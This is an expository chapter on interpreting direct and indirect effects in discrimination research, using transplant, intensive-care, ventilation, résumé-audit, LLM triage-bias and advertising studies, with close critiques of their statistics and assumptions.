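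## Three clinical studies read step by step

Three hospital studies from 2025 show how much work it takes to explain a direct effect after estimating it. They examine access to liver transplants, survival in intensive care and the use of ventilators.

### Private insurance and the transplant waiting list

A patient who needs a new liver must first get onto a transplant waiting list. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, a committee decides whether to add the patient to the list after a long evaluation, which includes a psychosocial review. In this review, a social worker considers the patient's substance use, psychiatric history, family support, housing, transport and other factors, and gives an opinion. Khan and colleagues asked whether a patient's socioeconomic position affects the committee's decision, and how much of the effect runs through the psychosocial review.

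They used private insurance as a stand-in for a good socioeconomic position. The mediator is the social worker's opinion, which they reduced from a four-point scale to two values, support and caution. Their diagram has two routes from insurance to the decision:

- private insurance → social worker's opinion → listing
- private insurance → listing

Age, sex, race or ethnicity, and neighbourhood deprivation are the confounders. They may also influence whether a patient finishes the evaluation.

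The data cover patients referred to the clinic in 2016 and 2017. According to the paper's text, 361 of 497 patients had complete data, but its tables show 419 of 593.

| | Referred | Finished the evaluation | Listed, of those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 375 | 280 (75%) | 179 (64%) |
| Black | 122 | 81 (66%) | 36 (44%) |
| Hispanic or other | 96 | 58 (60%) | 32 (55%) |
| All | 593 | 419 (71%) | 247 (59%) |

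The White and Black rows alone add up to 497 and 361, so the estimates probably leave out everyone else, although the paper describes a model with three racial categories and doesn't mention an exclusion. The third group was the least likely to finish the evaluation. The finding that reweighting for selection barely changed the results may therefore not hold for everyone the clinic saw.

Among the 419 patients, the committee listed 72% of those with private insurance and 50% of those without, a ratio of 1.44. The estimates below are adjusted for the confounders and for selection. Ratios above 1 favour privately insured patients.

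| Effect of private insurance on listing | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.39 | 1.19 to 1.67 |
| Direct | 1.26 | 1.05 to 1.49 |
| Indirect, through the psychosocial review | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.19 |

If the listing rate started at 50%, the direct effect would raise it by about 13 percentage points to 63%, and the indirect effect would raise it by about 6 more to 69%. Khan and colleagues don't say how they calculated the intervals. Most of the intervals extend further above the estimate than below it, as percentile intervals for a ratio often do.

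Khan and colleagues name other routes that count as direct, including the cause and severity of the liver disease, other illnesses and the surgical assessment, since poorer patients may reach the clinic at a later stage. Suppose the committee never looks at insurance and lists 80% of medically suitable patients and 30% of the rest. If 66% of privately insured patients and 40% of the others are suitable, the committee lists 63% and 50%, a ratio of 1.26. A 26-point difference in suitability is large, but a difference of only 5 points would give a ratio of 1.05, enough to bring the lower limit of the interval down to 1.

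The direct effect may also include part of the psychosocial route. If the committee saw the full four-point rating, any influence of differences within "support" or within "caution" counts as direct.

Illness could also bias the split between direct and indirect effects. Khan and colleagues write that they don't need data on disease because their formula covers only the route through the review, but this holds only if disease doesn't influence the review. Social workers consider substance use, and alcohol causes a large share of serious liver disease. Drinking could therefore affect both the social worker's opinion and, through disease, the committee's decision. If people with worse insurance get less help with drinking, it could be a confounder that the attribute influences, like the doctor visits in the care programme, and the formula could give the wrong answer for both effects.

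The severity of an illness may also affect insurance status, because people who become too ill to work can lose the insurance that came with their job. This reverse causation would bias the estimated total effect as well.

The indirect effect is smaller, but it may still be unfair. Khan and colleagues point out that relatives of poorer patients may be unable to leave work for medical appointments, which could count against the patient in the review. Whether that is fair depends on how much such support improves transplant results, which the study doesn't examine.

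The study also doesn't test for racial discrimination, although the committee listed 64% of White patients and 44% of Black patients. The model treats race as a background characteristic, so it adjusts for race and doesn't split that gap into parts.

If the assumptions hold, private insurance helps patients get onto the list by some route other than the social worker's opinion, but this is not yet evidence that the committee prefers insured patients. Khan and colleagues mention disease-related variables in their data, so adding severity as a second mediator looks like a feasible next step. If the direct effect then fell to about 1, the hospital would have a medical explanation for the committee's decisions, though not for why poorer patients were sicker. If it stayed near 1.26, someone would need to ask the committee how it considers a patient's ability to pay.

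### A direct effect that favours the disadvantaged group

Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, did look for the cause of the direct effect they found. They asked why death rates after admission to intensive care differ between Indigenous and non-Indigenous Australians, and between Black and White Americans. Survival is an outcome, not an allocation like a committee's decision about who joins a waiting list, but the study still bears on allocation because its explanation concerns who enters intensive care.

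The Australian data cover 1,035,890 patients at 181 hospitals between 2018 and 2024, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous. The US data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at one Boston hospital, and cover 38,844 patients between 2008 and 2019, of whom 4,640 were Black. The diagram is the standard fairness model:

- The confounders are age and sex, plus socioeconomic status in Australia, which the researchers inferred from postcodes.
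- The mediators are chronic illness, the diagnosis at admission, the severity of the illness and whether the admission was planned.
- The outcome is death in hospital.

The table gives the difference in death rates in percentage points and its three parts. A positive number means more deaths among minority patients. (The paper subtracts in the other direction, so its signs are reversed.)

| | Australia | United States |
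|---|---|---|
| Difference in death rates | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Confounded part | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect effect | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct effect | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Minority patients have a higher raw death rate than majority patients in Australia and a lower one in the US, but each of the three parts of the difference has the same sign in both countries. The confounded part favours minority patients because they were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 in the US. The indirect effect counts against them because they had worse chronic health and more urgent admissions. In Australia, 69% of Indigenous patients were admitted for medical rather than surgical reasons, compared with 45% of the others, and medical admissions are more dangerous. The direct effect favours minority patients, who were less likely to die than majority patients with the same age, diagnosis and recorded severity.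 The paper reports that all these effects are statistically significant but shows their intervals only in a chart.

A difference labelled "confounded" can still reflect disadvantage. Race doesn't change anyone's age, but the authors think minority patients enter intensive care younger mostly because of chronic illness and poor access to doctors. If so, the age difference among *patients* is partly a result of disadvantage. Socioeconomic status could also be a mediator, since being Indigenous may well affect a person's income and where they can live.

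### From the residual to an explanation

Equating direct effects with discrimination would imply that hospitals in both countries favour minority patients. Plečko and colleagues considered several other explanations.

They first considered missing confounders. The US data contain no measure of socioeconomic status, but poverty raises the risk of death, and in the Australian data, Indigenous patients were poorer. Adding such a measure should therefore increase the apparent advantage of minority patients. This argument applies only to hidden factors that harm minority patients.

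Next they tested whether the size of the effect depends on the mediators. It does in both countries, so they estimated the effect separately for four age groups and three types of admission. The advantage appeared among medical admissions in both countries, but not among surgical ones. A biological explanation is less likely because a biological advantage should also help surgical patients, and because Indigenous Australians and Black Americans have very different ancestry.

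Both groups are socially disadvantaged, which led the researchers to a hypothesis about admissions. If a group has poor access to family doctors, more of its members end up in intensive care with conditions that earlier treatment would have prevented. Some of these patients are less ill than they appear from their records, which lowers the group's death rate.

Suppose that in each of two populations of 10,000 people, 100 people a year become seriously ill in a way that no family doctor could have prevented, and 10% of them die in intensive care. One population has poor primary care, so another 100 of its members arrive with preventable conditions. Their records show the same severity, but only 4% of them die. This population has 14 deaths among 200 patients (7%), while the other has 10 among 100 (10%). The direct effect is 3 percentage points in favour of the population with poor primary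 care, even though the hospital treats everyone alike and more of that population's members die.

Plečko and colleagues could check part of this hypothesis because the Australian database covers 98% of the country's intensive care units. They divided each group's admissions by its census population and adjusted for age. Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery.

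They then compared the 12 combinations of age group and admission type. Where Indigenous people had a higher relative risk of admission, they also tended to have a larger survival advantage, with a correlation of 0.45 and an interval from 0.22 to 0.68. The researchers calculated this interval by resampling patients, so it does not account for there being only 12 combinations. If we treat those as 12 independent data points, the interval widens to about −0.17 to 0.81, which is much weaker support for a correlation.

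Minority patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care. Across the 12 combinations, this higher readmission risk correlated with the survival advantage, at 0.74 in Australia and 0.81 in the US. This fits the hypothesis, since people who can't see a doctor before a crisis may also lack follow-up care after it.

Poor primary care is a plausible explanation, but the data don't prove it. High admission rates also reflect how common each disease is, which the researchers acknowledge they didn't include in the analysis. Small or remote hospitals might also send less severely ill patients to intensive care because their ordinary wards can't monitor them, which would produce the same survival advantage. A better test would be to compare regions where primary care improved with regions where it didn't. The researchers' map of Indigenous people's relative risk of admission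 by region could help with this. In the most extreme areas, the risk was ten times that of other residents.

For studying allocation, the figure for planned surgery matters at least as much as the direct effect. Hospitals ration planned operations, and Indigenous Australians were less likely to enter intensive care after one despite their worse health. Patients may have declined surgery or lived too far away, or doctors may have referred fewer of them. An analysis of deaths in intensive care can't detect this disadvantage, because people who never had the operation aren't in the data.

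Plečko and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from the sign of an effect whether a group suffers discrimination. In their study, for example, the direct effect favours minority patients but probably results from worse care earlier.

### How the effect changes over six months

Deaths in hospital are an incomplete measure, because a patient who goes home and dies a week later counts as a survivor. If Indigenous patients left hospital earlier, that alone could create an apparent survival advantage. In the 2026 follow-up study, Plečko used dates of death from the national register as well as the hospital database, and estimated survival for up to 180 days after admission. The data run from January 2023 to July 2024 and cover 249,958 Australian patients, 10,436 of them Indigenous. They come from the same database as the earlier study and overlap with it in time, so the results are not an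 independent replication.

Over the first three weeks, non-Indigenous patients increasingly had the better survival rate. The gap then narrowed, and after about 80 days its interval included zero. By day 180, the estimate slightly favoured Indigenous patients. The three parts behaved differently:

- The direct effect favoured Indigenous patients. It grew until about day 50 and then stayed level.
- The indirect effect cost them almost 3 percentage points of survival by day 50 and continued to grow until day 180.
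- The confounded part, which probably reflects their younger age, favoured them more and more.

The direct advantage persisted when the data included later deaths, so early discharge alone doesn't explain it. Its timing also fits the idea that some Indigenous patients were less severely ill than their records indicated. A difference in severity should matter most in the weeks around the crisis, whereas chronic illness continues to cause deaths for months. But a difference in treatment during the first weeks could produce the same curve.

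The evidence on readmission became weaker. A patient who dies can't return to intensive care, so Plečko estimated how often patients would return if nobody died. This estimate depends on how closely the risks of death and readmission are related, which can't be determined from the data, so he tried three values for the strength of that relationship. As in the earlier study, the estimated direct effect was more readmissions for Indigenous patients, but the intervals were too wide for a firm conclusion.

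### Oxygen readings and ventilators

Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, which could delay treatment. Zhang and colleagues asked whether this error affects how often and how long doctors use invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe.

The diagram has two sets of mediators. One contains the oxygen readings, which are the oximeter's estimate, the more accurate arterial blood test result and the difference between the two. The other contains measurements such as lactate, temperature and breathing rate, which may also influence the oxygen readings. The confounders are sex, age and the patient's health before admission.

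The main result is the effect along the path race → oxygen readings → ventilation. The paper calls it the "V-specific direct effect", where V stands for the oxygen readings. "Direct" means only that race affects the readings without going through the other measurements; the readings still mediate the effect on ventilation. The natural direct effect, which bypasses both sets of mediators, is a separate result.

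The data come from eICU, a database of intensive care units across the US, and from MIMIC-IV. Positive numbers mean that doctors ventilate Black patients more often or for longer than White patients.

| | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 37,222 | 4,897 |
| Black patients | about 4,000 | about 400 |
| Effect through oxygen readings on the ventilation rate | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
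| Effect through oxygen readings on duration | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |
| Natural direct effect on the ventilation rate | negative | positive |
| Natural direct effect on duration | positive | negative |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors in the readings have little effect on whether doctors start ventilation and more effect on how long it lasts. They suggest that doctors rely on other information when they decide whether to ventilate.

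### Are the intervals too narrow?

Zhang and colleagues computed these narrow intervals from 500 bootstrap iterations, for which they report "the mean and 95% confidence intervals". They don't specify in the paper or its appendices whether these are percentile intervals or intervals for the mean of the 500 replicates. Their published code should settle the question.

If they are intervals for the mean, the correct ones are about 22 times as wide (the square root of 500):

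| Effect through oxygen readings | Interval as published | Interval if 22 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation rate, eICU | −0.23 to −0.19 points | −0.7 to +0.2 points |
| Ventilation rate, MIMIC-IV | −0.56 to −0.36 points | −2.7 to +1.8 points |
| Duration, eICU | 2.2 to 2.5 hours | −1 to +6 hours |
| Duration, MIMIC-IV | 6.9 to 7.9 hours | −4 to +19 hours |

All four would then include zero.

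The paper's simulations suggest that the published intervals are intervals for the mean rather than percentile intervals. With 32,000 simulated patients modelled on MIMIC-IV, the standard error for the effect on the ventilation rate was about 0.4 points. With 4,897 patients, it should be about 1 point. The published interval implies a standard error of 1.1 points if it is an interval for the mean and 0.05 points if it is a percentile interval. For eICU, the match is weaker, but the interval for the mean is still closer. The simulations imply a standard error of about 0.65 points, compared with 0.23 for an interval for the mean and 0.01 for a percentile interval.

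Until someone checks the code, it seems safest to treat the extra 7.4 hours as a possibility, not a finding. The reassuring result about the ventilation rate also becomes less certain. The MIMIC-IV data might be compatible with a reduction of more than 2 points for Black patients.

### What the route through oxygen readings includes

Even with correct intervals, the effect through oxygen readings wouldn't measure only the harm from faulty oximeters. The mediator includes the arterial blood test, which shows the patient's actual oxygen level. If Black patients in Boston had less oxygen in their blood than White patients whose other measurements were similar, longer ventilation could be the right treatment, and the extra hours would still count towards this effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variables in this set are not unfair in themselves.

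The way the study summarised the readings causes another problem. It averaged each patient's readings from admission until ventilation began, or until discharge if it never did, and gave the latest ones the most weight. A ventilated patient's average therefore reflects the hours just before ventilation, while an unventilated patient's reflects the hours before discharge. The mediator thus depends partly on the decision it is supposed to explain, as the credit scores did in the New York mortgage study. In the analysis of how long ventilation lasted, the average leaves out every reading taken during ventilation, although doctors use those readings to decide when to remove the tube.

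Selection may also affect the results. The analysis covers only patients who stayed at least 24 hours and had an arterial blood test within five minutes of an oximeter reading. Doctors are more likely to order that test when they are worried, and a falsely high oximeter reading makes them less worried. The data could therefore be missing the patients whom the device harms most.

Lung damage is an obvious candidate for the hidden common cause that would invalidate the formula, because it changes both a patient's breathing rate and oxygen level.

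The comparison with simpler methods is useful however these problems are resolved. Ignoring lactate, breathing rate and the other measurements could make the estimated effect through oxygen readings larger or even change its sign. An earlier analysis of oxygen treatment left out such measurements.

### Direct effects with opposite signs

In eICU, the natural direct effect is that doctors ventilate Black patients less often but for longer, while in MIMIC-IV it is that they do so more often but for less time. Zhang and colleagues define the direct effect on the ventilation rate by holding both the oxygen readings and the other measurements at the values they would have for White patients. The effect therefore accounts for the recorded part of patients' condition in intensive care, although they describe it as adjusted for health before admission but not for that condition.

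The signs may differ because eICU combines many hospitals and the analysis doesn't adjust for which one a patient is in. If Black patients more often go to hospitals that ventilate fewer people, and only the sickest, the direct effect would be negative for the rate and positive for duration even if every hospital treated its own patients alike. This would resemble the mortgage gap that shrank when applicants to the same lender were compared. Differences between hospitals can't affect the MIMIC-IV result, since that dataset covers a single hospital, but it includes only about 400 Black patients, so chance could easily determine the sign.

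The sign also doesn't show which group is better off. A place on a transplant list is clearly a benefit, but ventilation can save one patient's life and expose another to needless risk. Longer time on a ventilator might mean that doctors persisted with treatment, they were slow to remove the tube, or the patient was already sicker. A researcher would have to establish which patients needed a ventilator, and for how long, before interpreting either direct effect as unfair treatment.

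## Changing the attribute by experiment, and what that change means

The transplant records could not show whether the committee at Johns Hopkins prefers insured patients or responds to something correlated with insurance. A researcher could get closer to an answer by writing fictitious patient files, stating private insurance in a random half of them, and asking committee members which patients they would list.

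Social scientists call such an experiment an audit study. In the best-known one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned Black-sounding or White-sounding names to fictitious résumés and sent them to US employers. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*). A better résumé also helped applicants with White-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names.

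### What a swap identifies

An audit study estimates a controlled direct effect of the signal, because the researcher fixes everything else in the file. In the original care programme, changing the group stated on the file would lower the approval rate by 15 percentage points for a high-need file and by 5 for a low-need file. The average effect therefore depends on which files the researcher writes. It is −10 points with equal numbers of each, −9 with group 1's real mix and −11 with group 0's. A study that reports one figure should describe its files.

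The experiment rules out several innocent explanations for an unexplained gap. Nobody telephones the hospital on behalf of an invented applicant, so the advocates can't distort the result. A home nurse appears in both versions of a file or in neither, so it can't explain a difference between them. Errors in the analyst's record of need don't matter either, since the analyst wrote the file that the staff read. The experiment would still show a gap at the hospital whose staff fill in missing information by guessing from group averages, because they treat the two versions differently.

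When people make the decisions, the researcher usually compares averages, because a person who has seen one version of a file will recognise the other. If software starts each run afresh, the researcher can submit the same file twice, once with each label, and observe both potential outcomes for a single case. This also reveals effects that cancel out in an average, as at the startup that favoured young men and older women.

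A swap test can detect discrimination only at the step it tests. Employers may still discriminate at the interview, which a test of callbacks doesn't cover. The hospital software that predicted costs would have passed a swap test on race, because race was not among its inputs and the bias came from the choice to predict costs.

### Why a swap test needs a baseline

Software can also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the label. If a model approves a borderline file half the time, two runs of the same file will give different answers half the time. A researcher who counts changed answers would mistake these differences for an effect of the label.

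Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, checked for this. They asked ten language models to sort children arriving at an emergency department into five levels of urgency. For each of 352 real cases, they recorded the model's answer, added one line of context, such as the child's race or language, and asked again. The prompt told the models to ignore such information. These are the results for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B:

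| Added label | Answers that changed | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 19.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| English-speaking | 19.0% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.9% | 8.8% | 17.1% |

In the second row, adding "Black" changed 19% of the answers, but adding "White" changed 16%, so the 19% alone doesn't measure the effect of being Black. Randomness doesn't explain these changes, because this model gave identical answers in five runs of the unlabelled cases. (Another model was consistent across all five runs in fewer than 4% of cases, and the researchers dropped it from the bias analysis.) Adding almost any line seems able to change the model's answer. Every labelled version also contains a heading, "Additional Patient Context", that the unlabelled version lacks.

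A test for racial discrimination should therefore compare "Black" with "White" rather than with no label. The published rates don't allow that comparison case by case. Adding "White" changed 56 answers, and adding "Black" changed 67. If all 56 answers that changed under "White" changed the same way under "Black", the two labels led to different answers for 11 children. If no child's answer changed under both labels, the two labels led to different answers for 123 children.

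The language labels give a clearer result because they have opposite effects. "English-speaking" mostly made the answers less urgent, while needing an interpreter mostly made them more urgent. Whether this harms anyone is debatable, since a nurse might reasonably be cautious about a child whose parents can't easily describe the symptoms.

Aljohani and colleagues also trained a version of the model on triage cases. Adding "White" to the file then changed 4.8% of its answers, and adding "Black" changed 4.3%. A model could get low figures by ignoring everything added to the file, so the researchers also added medical facts. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, the trained model raised the urgency every time. This check is useful, but it doesn't rule out bias that the model learned from the nurses' past ratings if that bias depends on how staff describe symptoms rather than on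 the race label.

### Realistic applicants instead of swapped names

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, object to swap tests for a different reason. Inserting names at random removes the usual links in the data between sex or race and education, experience and location. The test can therefore show that a model responds to a name, but not how much of the gap among real applicants comes from names and how much from qualifications.

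They therefore built 60,884 résumés to resemble the US workforce in five occupations. The construction has four steps:

1. Take the sex, race, age, state and education of real workers from a large census survey.
2. Predict each person's years of experience from a second survey that follows people's careers.
3. Draw a first name from those common for the person's sex and age, and a surname from those common for their race.
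4. Turn the profile into a résumé by fixed rules, without stating the person's sex or race.

Four language models scored the text from 0 to 100 for suitability. Four models that can read images scored pictures of the résumés, with and without an artificial portrait. Yu and colleagues then split the effect of sex or race into an effect through education and experience, an effect through name and state, and a direct effect. Switching qualifications before names can give a different split from switching names first, so they averaged the two orders. Two of the results for sex are below, in points on the 100-point scale with 95% intervals. Positive numbers favour men.

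| | Software developers, Llama 3.1 8B | Accountants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | +1.19 (1.00 to 1.39) | +1.08 (0.90 to 1.26) |
| Through education and experience | +2.76 (2.25 to 3.27) | +2.03 (1.52 to 2.55) |
| Through name and state | −1.46 (−2.07 to −0.95) | −6.21 (−6.84 to −5.59) |
| Direct effect | −0.11 (−0.43 to 0.21) | +5.25 (4.76 to 5.71) |

The results for software developers show what the method adds. Men scored higher overall because of their recorded qualifications, although names and states favoured women. Researchers would probably have seen a bias against men if they had only swapped names, and a bias against women if they had only compared average scores.

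The results for accountants are harder to believe. These résumés reveal an applicant's sex only through the name, state, education and experience. Two résumés that agree on all of these, and on age and race, can differ only in random details such as the name of a fictional school, so the true direct effect of sex should be zero. Yet Yu and colleagues report a direct effect whose interval excludes zero in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé had no portrait, far more than the four or so expected by chance.

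The researchers conclude that the models infer sex or race from names or education and use it directly. But in their own diagram, an inference from a name is an indirect effect, because it passes through the name. The direct effects more likely come from the estimation method. To make the calculations stable, the researchers grouped first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, the states into four regions, and seven levels of education into three. The effects of differences within these categories count as direct, as they did when a simulation reduced a mediator to "high" and "low". There is also little overlap between the sexes, because very few men have female-typical names. The method has to estimate how a model would score such men, and an error in that estimate raises one effect and lowers the other by the same amount. The large opposite effects for the accountants, +5.25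 and −6.21, seem to result from such errors.

The portraits create a direct route. For construction labourers, the direct effect of sex in the model InternVL2-8B was 0.14 points without a portrait (0.06 to 0.21) and 7.36 points with one (6.94 to 7.78). For accountants, the same model's direct effect rose only from −0.03 to 0.14. Yu and colleagues saw a noticeable increase in 8 of 20 comparisons. The image generator may have varied hairstyles or glasses along with sex, so part of the large effect for labourers could come from those differences.

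The models in this study are no longer current, so its design matters more than its scores. That design could be simpler. Anyone who can run the model can take realistic résumés of female accountants, replace the first names with those of male accountants of the same age, and run them again. The average change in score is the effect of the names among realistic applicants. Keeping the women's names but giving them men's education and experience would measure the effect through qualifications. The tester can submit every combination that the mediation formula would otherwise have to predict, so neither thin overlap nor a hidden common cause of the file and the score can bias the comparison.

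### An extra arm for the advertising algorithm

Sometimes the researcher can't rerun the software but can control what it receives. On Facebook, an advertiser who compares two advertisements also gets two different audiences, because the platform's algorithm shows each one to the people it expects to respond. Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, designed an experiment to separate the algorithm's reaction to an advertisement from the users' reaction. What they changed was a phrase in the advertisement, not anything about the users, and they measured the share of showings that went to women. The experiment had three versions, or arms:

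1. A general advertisement.
2. The same visible advertisement, with a phrase aimed at women added only to the data that the algorithm reads.
3. An advertisement with the phrase in those data and the words "Women applicants encouraged" in the visible text.

The difference between arms 1 and 2 is the indirect effect, through the algorithm. The difference between arms 2 and 3 is the direct effect of the visible words. Arm 2 combines the general advertisement with the delivery that the phrase would trigger. This is the equivalent of Y(1, M(0)), which no record contains. Its average is the average in that arm, so no cross-world assumption is necessary. The design resembles the split attribute that Robins and colleagues proposed, with one marker for the algorithm and another for the users.

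Women received 34.5% of the showings in arm 1, 36.6% in arm 2 and 35.9% in arm 3, with about 33,600 to 33,900 showings in each. Pal and Susarla give standard errors for these effects, from which the approximate 95% intervals follow:

| Effect on women's share | Estimate (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect, through the algorithm | +2.07 | 1.84 | −1.5 to +5.7 |
| Direct, through the visible words | −0.68 | 2.12 | −4.8 to +3.5 |
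| Total | +1.39 | 2.19 | −2.9 to +5.7 |

All three intervals include zero. The paper also reports much narrower intervals, such as 18.0 to 18.9 points, but those come from a simulation with a deliberately large effect. A second experiment, with a lower bid for each showing, had only about 1,600 showings and was even less precise. Its estimate of the indirect effect was −0.83, with a standard error of 8.2.

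The estimate is imprecise despite the many showings because the algorithm's behaviour varies from day to day and the experiment lasted only a week. If every showing were independent, the standard error would be 0.37 and the indirect effect would look highly significant. The same problem arose with the patients who shared a hospital. If the day-to-day variation stayed the same, Pal and Susarla would need nearly seven weeks of data for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2 points.

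They overstate these results in their summary. They write that about three quarters of the reallocation is due to the algorithm, which is 2.07 divided by the sum of 2.07 and 0.68. But these two effects have opposite signs, and they can't distinguish either from zero. They also state that an ordinary comparison of arms 1 and 3 understates the algorithm's role by about a factor of two, but 2.07 is only 1.5 times 1.39.

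The design has a weakness with this outcome too. It requires the algorithm to be in the same state in arms 2 and 3, and the algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. If the states were the same, women's share would be the same in both arms and the direct effect would be zero. Pal and Susarla acknowledge this and suggest that the algorithm learned from the users' responses in arm 3 and changed its behaviour, in which case the "direct" effect also includes the algorithm's reaction.

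Clicks are a better outcome for this design, because people can react to the visible words even when the audience is the same. But the three arms received about 24, 33 and 29 clicks, far too few to compare. The method is promising for job, loan or housing advertisements, where it matters whether the advertiser or the platform kept a group from seeing an offer, but this first trial doesn't establish which did.

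### Perceived race as the cause

A swap test changes a name or a line of text. Whether that amounts to changing someone's race is a long-standing dispute. Some statisticians count something as a cause only if an experimenter could in principle assign it, and nobody can assign a person's race.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the perception of race, which researchers can assign, rather than race itself. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* gives the example of randomly varying the race of fictitious patients to see how a clinician diagnoses or treats them.

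This proposal also sets the starting point of the effect at the moment when the decision-maker perceives the person's race. Anything settled before then is background, and anything after it may be part of the effect. In the Harvard case, the officers who gave the personal ratings could already know an applicant's race, so under this rule the rating comes after the perception, and holding it fixed could remove part of the effect under study. The rule clarifies the question, but leaving the rating out doesn't make up for the missing essays and letters.

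However, the rule narrows the inquiry. Once the loan officer opens the file, a credit score lowered by earlier discrimination counts as a background characteristic. An analysis of the officer's perception can then find no effect even if Black applicants have suffered systemic discrimination.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, suggest separating race into elements and studying some of them, for example by exposing people to a racial cue. In practice, this mainly means wording findings more carefully. A study that changes names measures the effect of those names, and another cue, such as a photograph or an accent, might have a larger or smaller effect.

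### The gap that would remain

Experiments are often impossible, but analysts of existing records still need to explain what the coefficient on race in a regression means. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) interpret it as the gap that would remain if an intervention made some other factor, such as income, equal across the groups. This interpretation does not require imagining a change in a person's race.

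In the original care programme, giving group 1 the same distribution of recorded need as group 0 would raise its approval rate from 37% to 43% and leave 11 points of the 17-point gap. Those 11 points equal the natural direct effect, but here they describe the gap that would remain after a change in need, which a hospital might be able to bring about.

The remaining-gap interpretation also helps with a recurring confusion in health research. The review *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that socioeconomic position at birth may be a confounder, while position in adulthood is often a mediator. The coefficient left after adjustment would then mean different things in the two cases. With the remaining-gap interpretation, the analyst can state in either case which factor the imagined policy equalises, and at what age.

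Changing the attribute by experiment affects the conclusion more than the calculation. The analyst must still assume that no hidden factor affects both need and approval, because otherwise raising recorded need would not produce the predicted 43%. Unmeasured factors can also still explain the remaining gap.

### Can the rest of the file stay fixed?

A more radical objection is that race partly consists of the features an analyst holds fixed. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) summarises the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann's version. If race is a social category made up of practices, institutions and expectations, then a diagram with race in one box and schooling in another misrepresents race, and no experiment could isolate its direct effect because it is not separate from those features.

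The article applies this to résumés. Suppose that part of being Black in the US labour market is having less chance to turn one's abilities into an impressive résumé. Greg and Jamal would then not be equally placed even if their résumés were identical, because Jamal probably had to overcome more to produce his. An employer who called both equally often would pass the audit, though one could argue that Jamal deserved more calls.

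*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) extends the objection to perceived race. Researchers studying whether prosecutors treat Black and White defendants differently commonly adjust for the defendant's criminal record and socioeconomic status. This adjustment might assume that perceiving someone as Black involves no beliefs about their status, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find implausible. Or it might assume that such beliefs are part of perceiving race but shouldn't count towards discrimination. The second assumption is a moral view about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that researchers present it as a technical choice.

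There is evidence that the features in a file shape perceived race. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* uses data on 330,000 workers in Brazil between 2003 and 2015. In more than 20% of cases, the employer's classification of a worker's race differed from the worker's own. Among people with the same skin tone, university graduates were 10 percentage points more likely to be perceived as White.

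An audit can find different callback gaps for two groups of résumés because the name changes perceived race more often in one group than in the other. Suppose a Black-sounding name lowers the callback rate by 8 percentage points on résumés without a degree and by 5 points on résumés with one. If the name affects callbacks only through perceived race, and changes that perception for 80% of readers in the first case and 50% in the second, the average effect among readers whose perception changed is 10 points in both. The smaller gap would then not show that employers discriminate less against graduates. In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, Rose calls this change in perceived identity the racial "first stage" and argues that researchers need to measure it. They could ask a separate group of readers to guess each applicant's race.

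Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers who test for discrimination to state what they think race is and what treatment would be fair given those social differences. They do not conclude that empirical tests are impossible. Their request changes little when the test swaps one input to a piece of software. If a model scores the same résumé lower with the name Jamal, it has responded to the name, whatever the right theory of race. The objection has more force against a finding of no effect, and against analyses of records that adjust for a dozen social characteristics and call the remainder the effect of race. Researchers then need a reason for holding each characteristic fixed, much as they did for each mediator.

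### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that names and schools partly constitute race, but they deny that this rules out causal claims. They give the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. We can explain a peck by saying that the object was crimson or that it was red. Changing a red object to blue also changes its shade, so color and shade don't belong in the same diagram as separate causes. But each can be a cause in its own diagram, and the two explanations agree because every shade of red has the same effect on the bird.

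They treat race in the same way, as a higher-level description of many particular features. Changing a name is one way to change race, just as replacing crimson with cyan is one way to replace red with blue. This works only if different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect on the decision, a condition they call causal consistency. The experiment must also compare applicants who ought to be treated similarly.

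One of their examples shows how the second requirement affects an experiment. A researcher sends a male and a female actor to job interviews with the same résumé and the same answers. If both wear skirts and make-up, the study compares a woman who follows the usual conventions with a man who breaks them. That is a sensible test of whether employers punish men for breaking conventions, but a researcher who wants to compare a typical man with a typical woman has to let the clothing differ. A researcher who holds clothing fixed has to argue that these are the right two people to compare, but doesn't have to claim that clothes have nothing to do with gender.

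The reply shows that race can coherently be described as a cause. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that whether race has one effect in a particular setting is still an empirical question. They note that changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, might affect callbacks differently from changing "Greg" to "Jamal". The two universities also differ in reputation, so a fair test would need signals that carry little information about ability.

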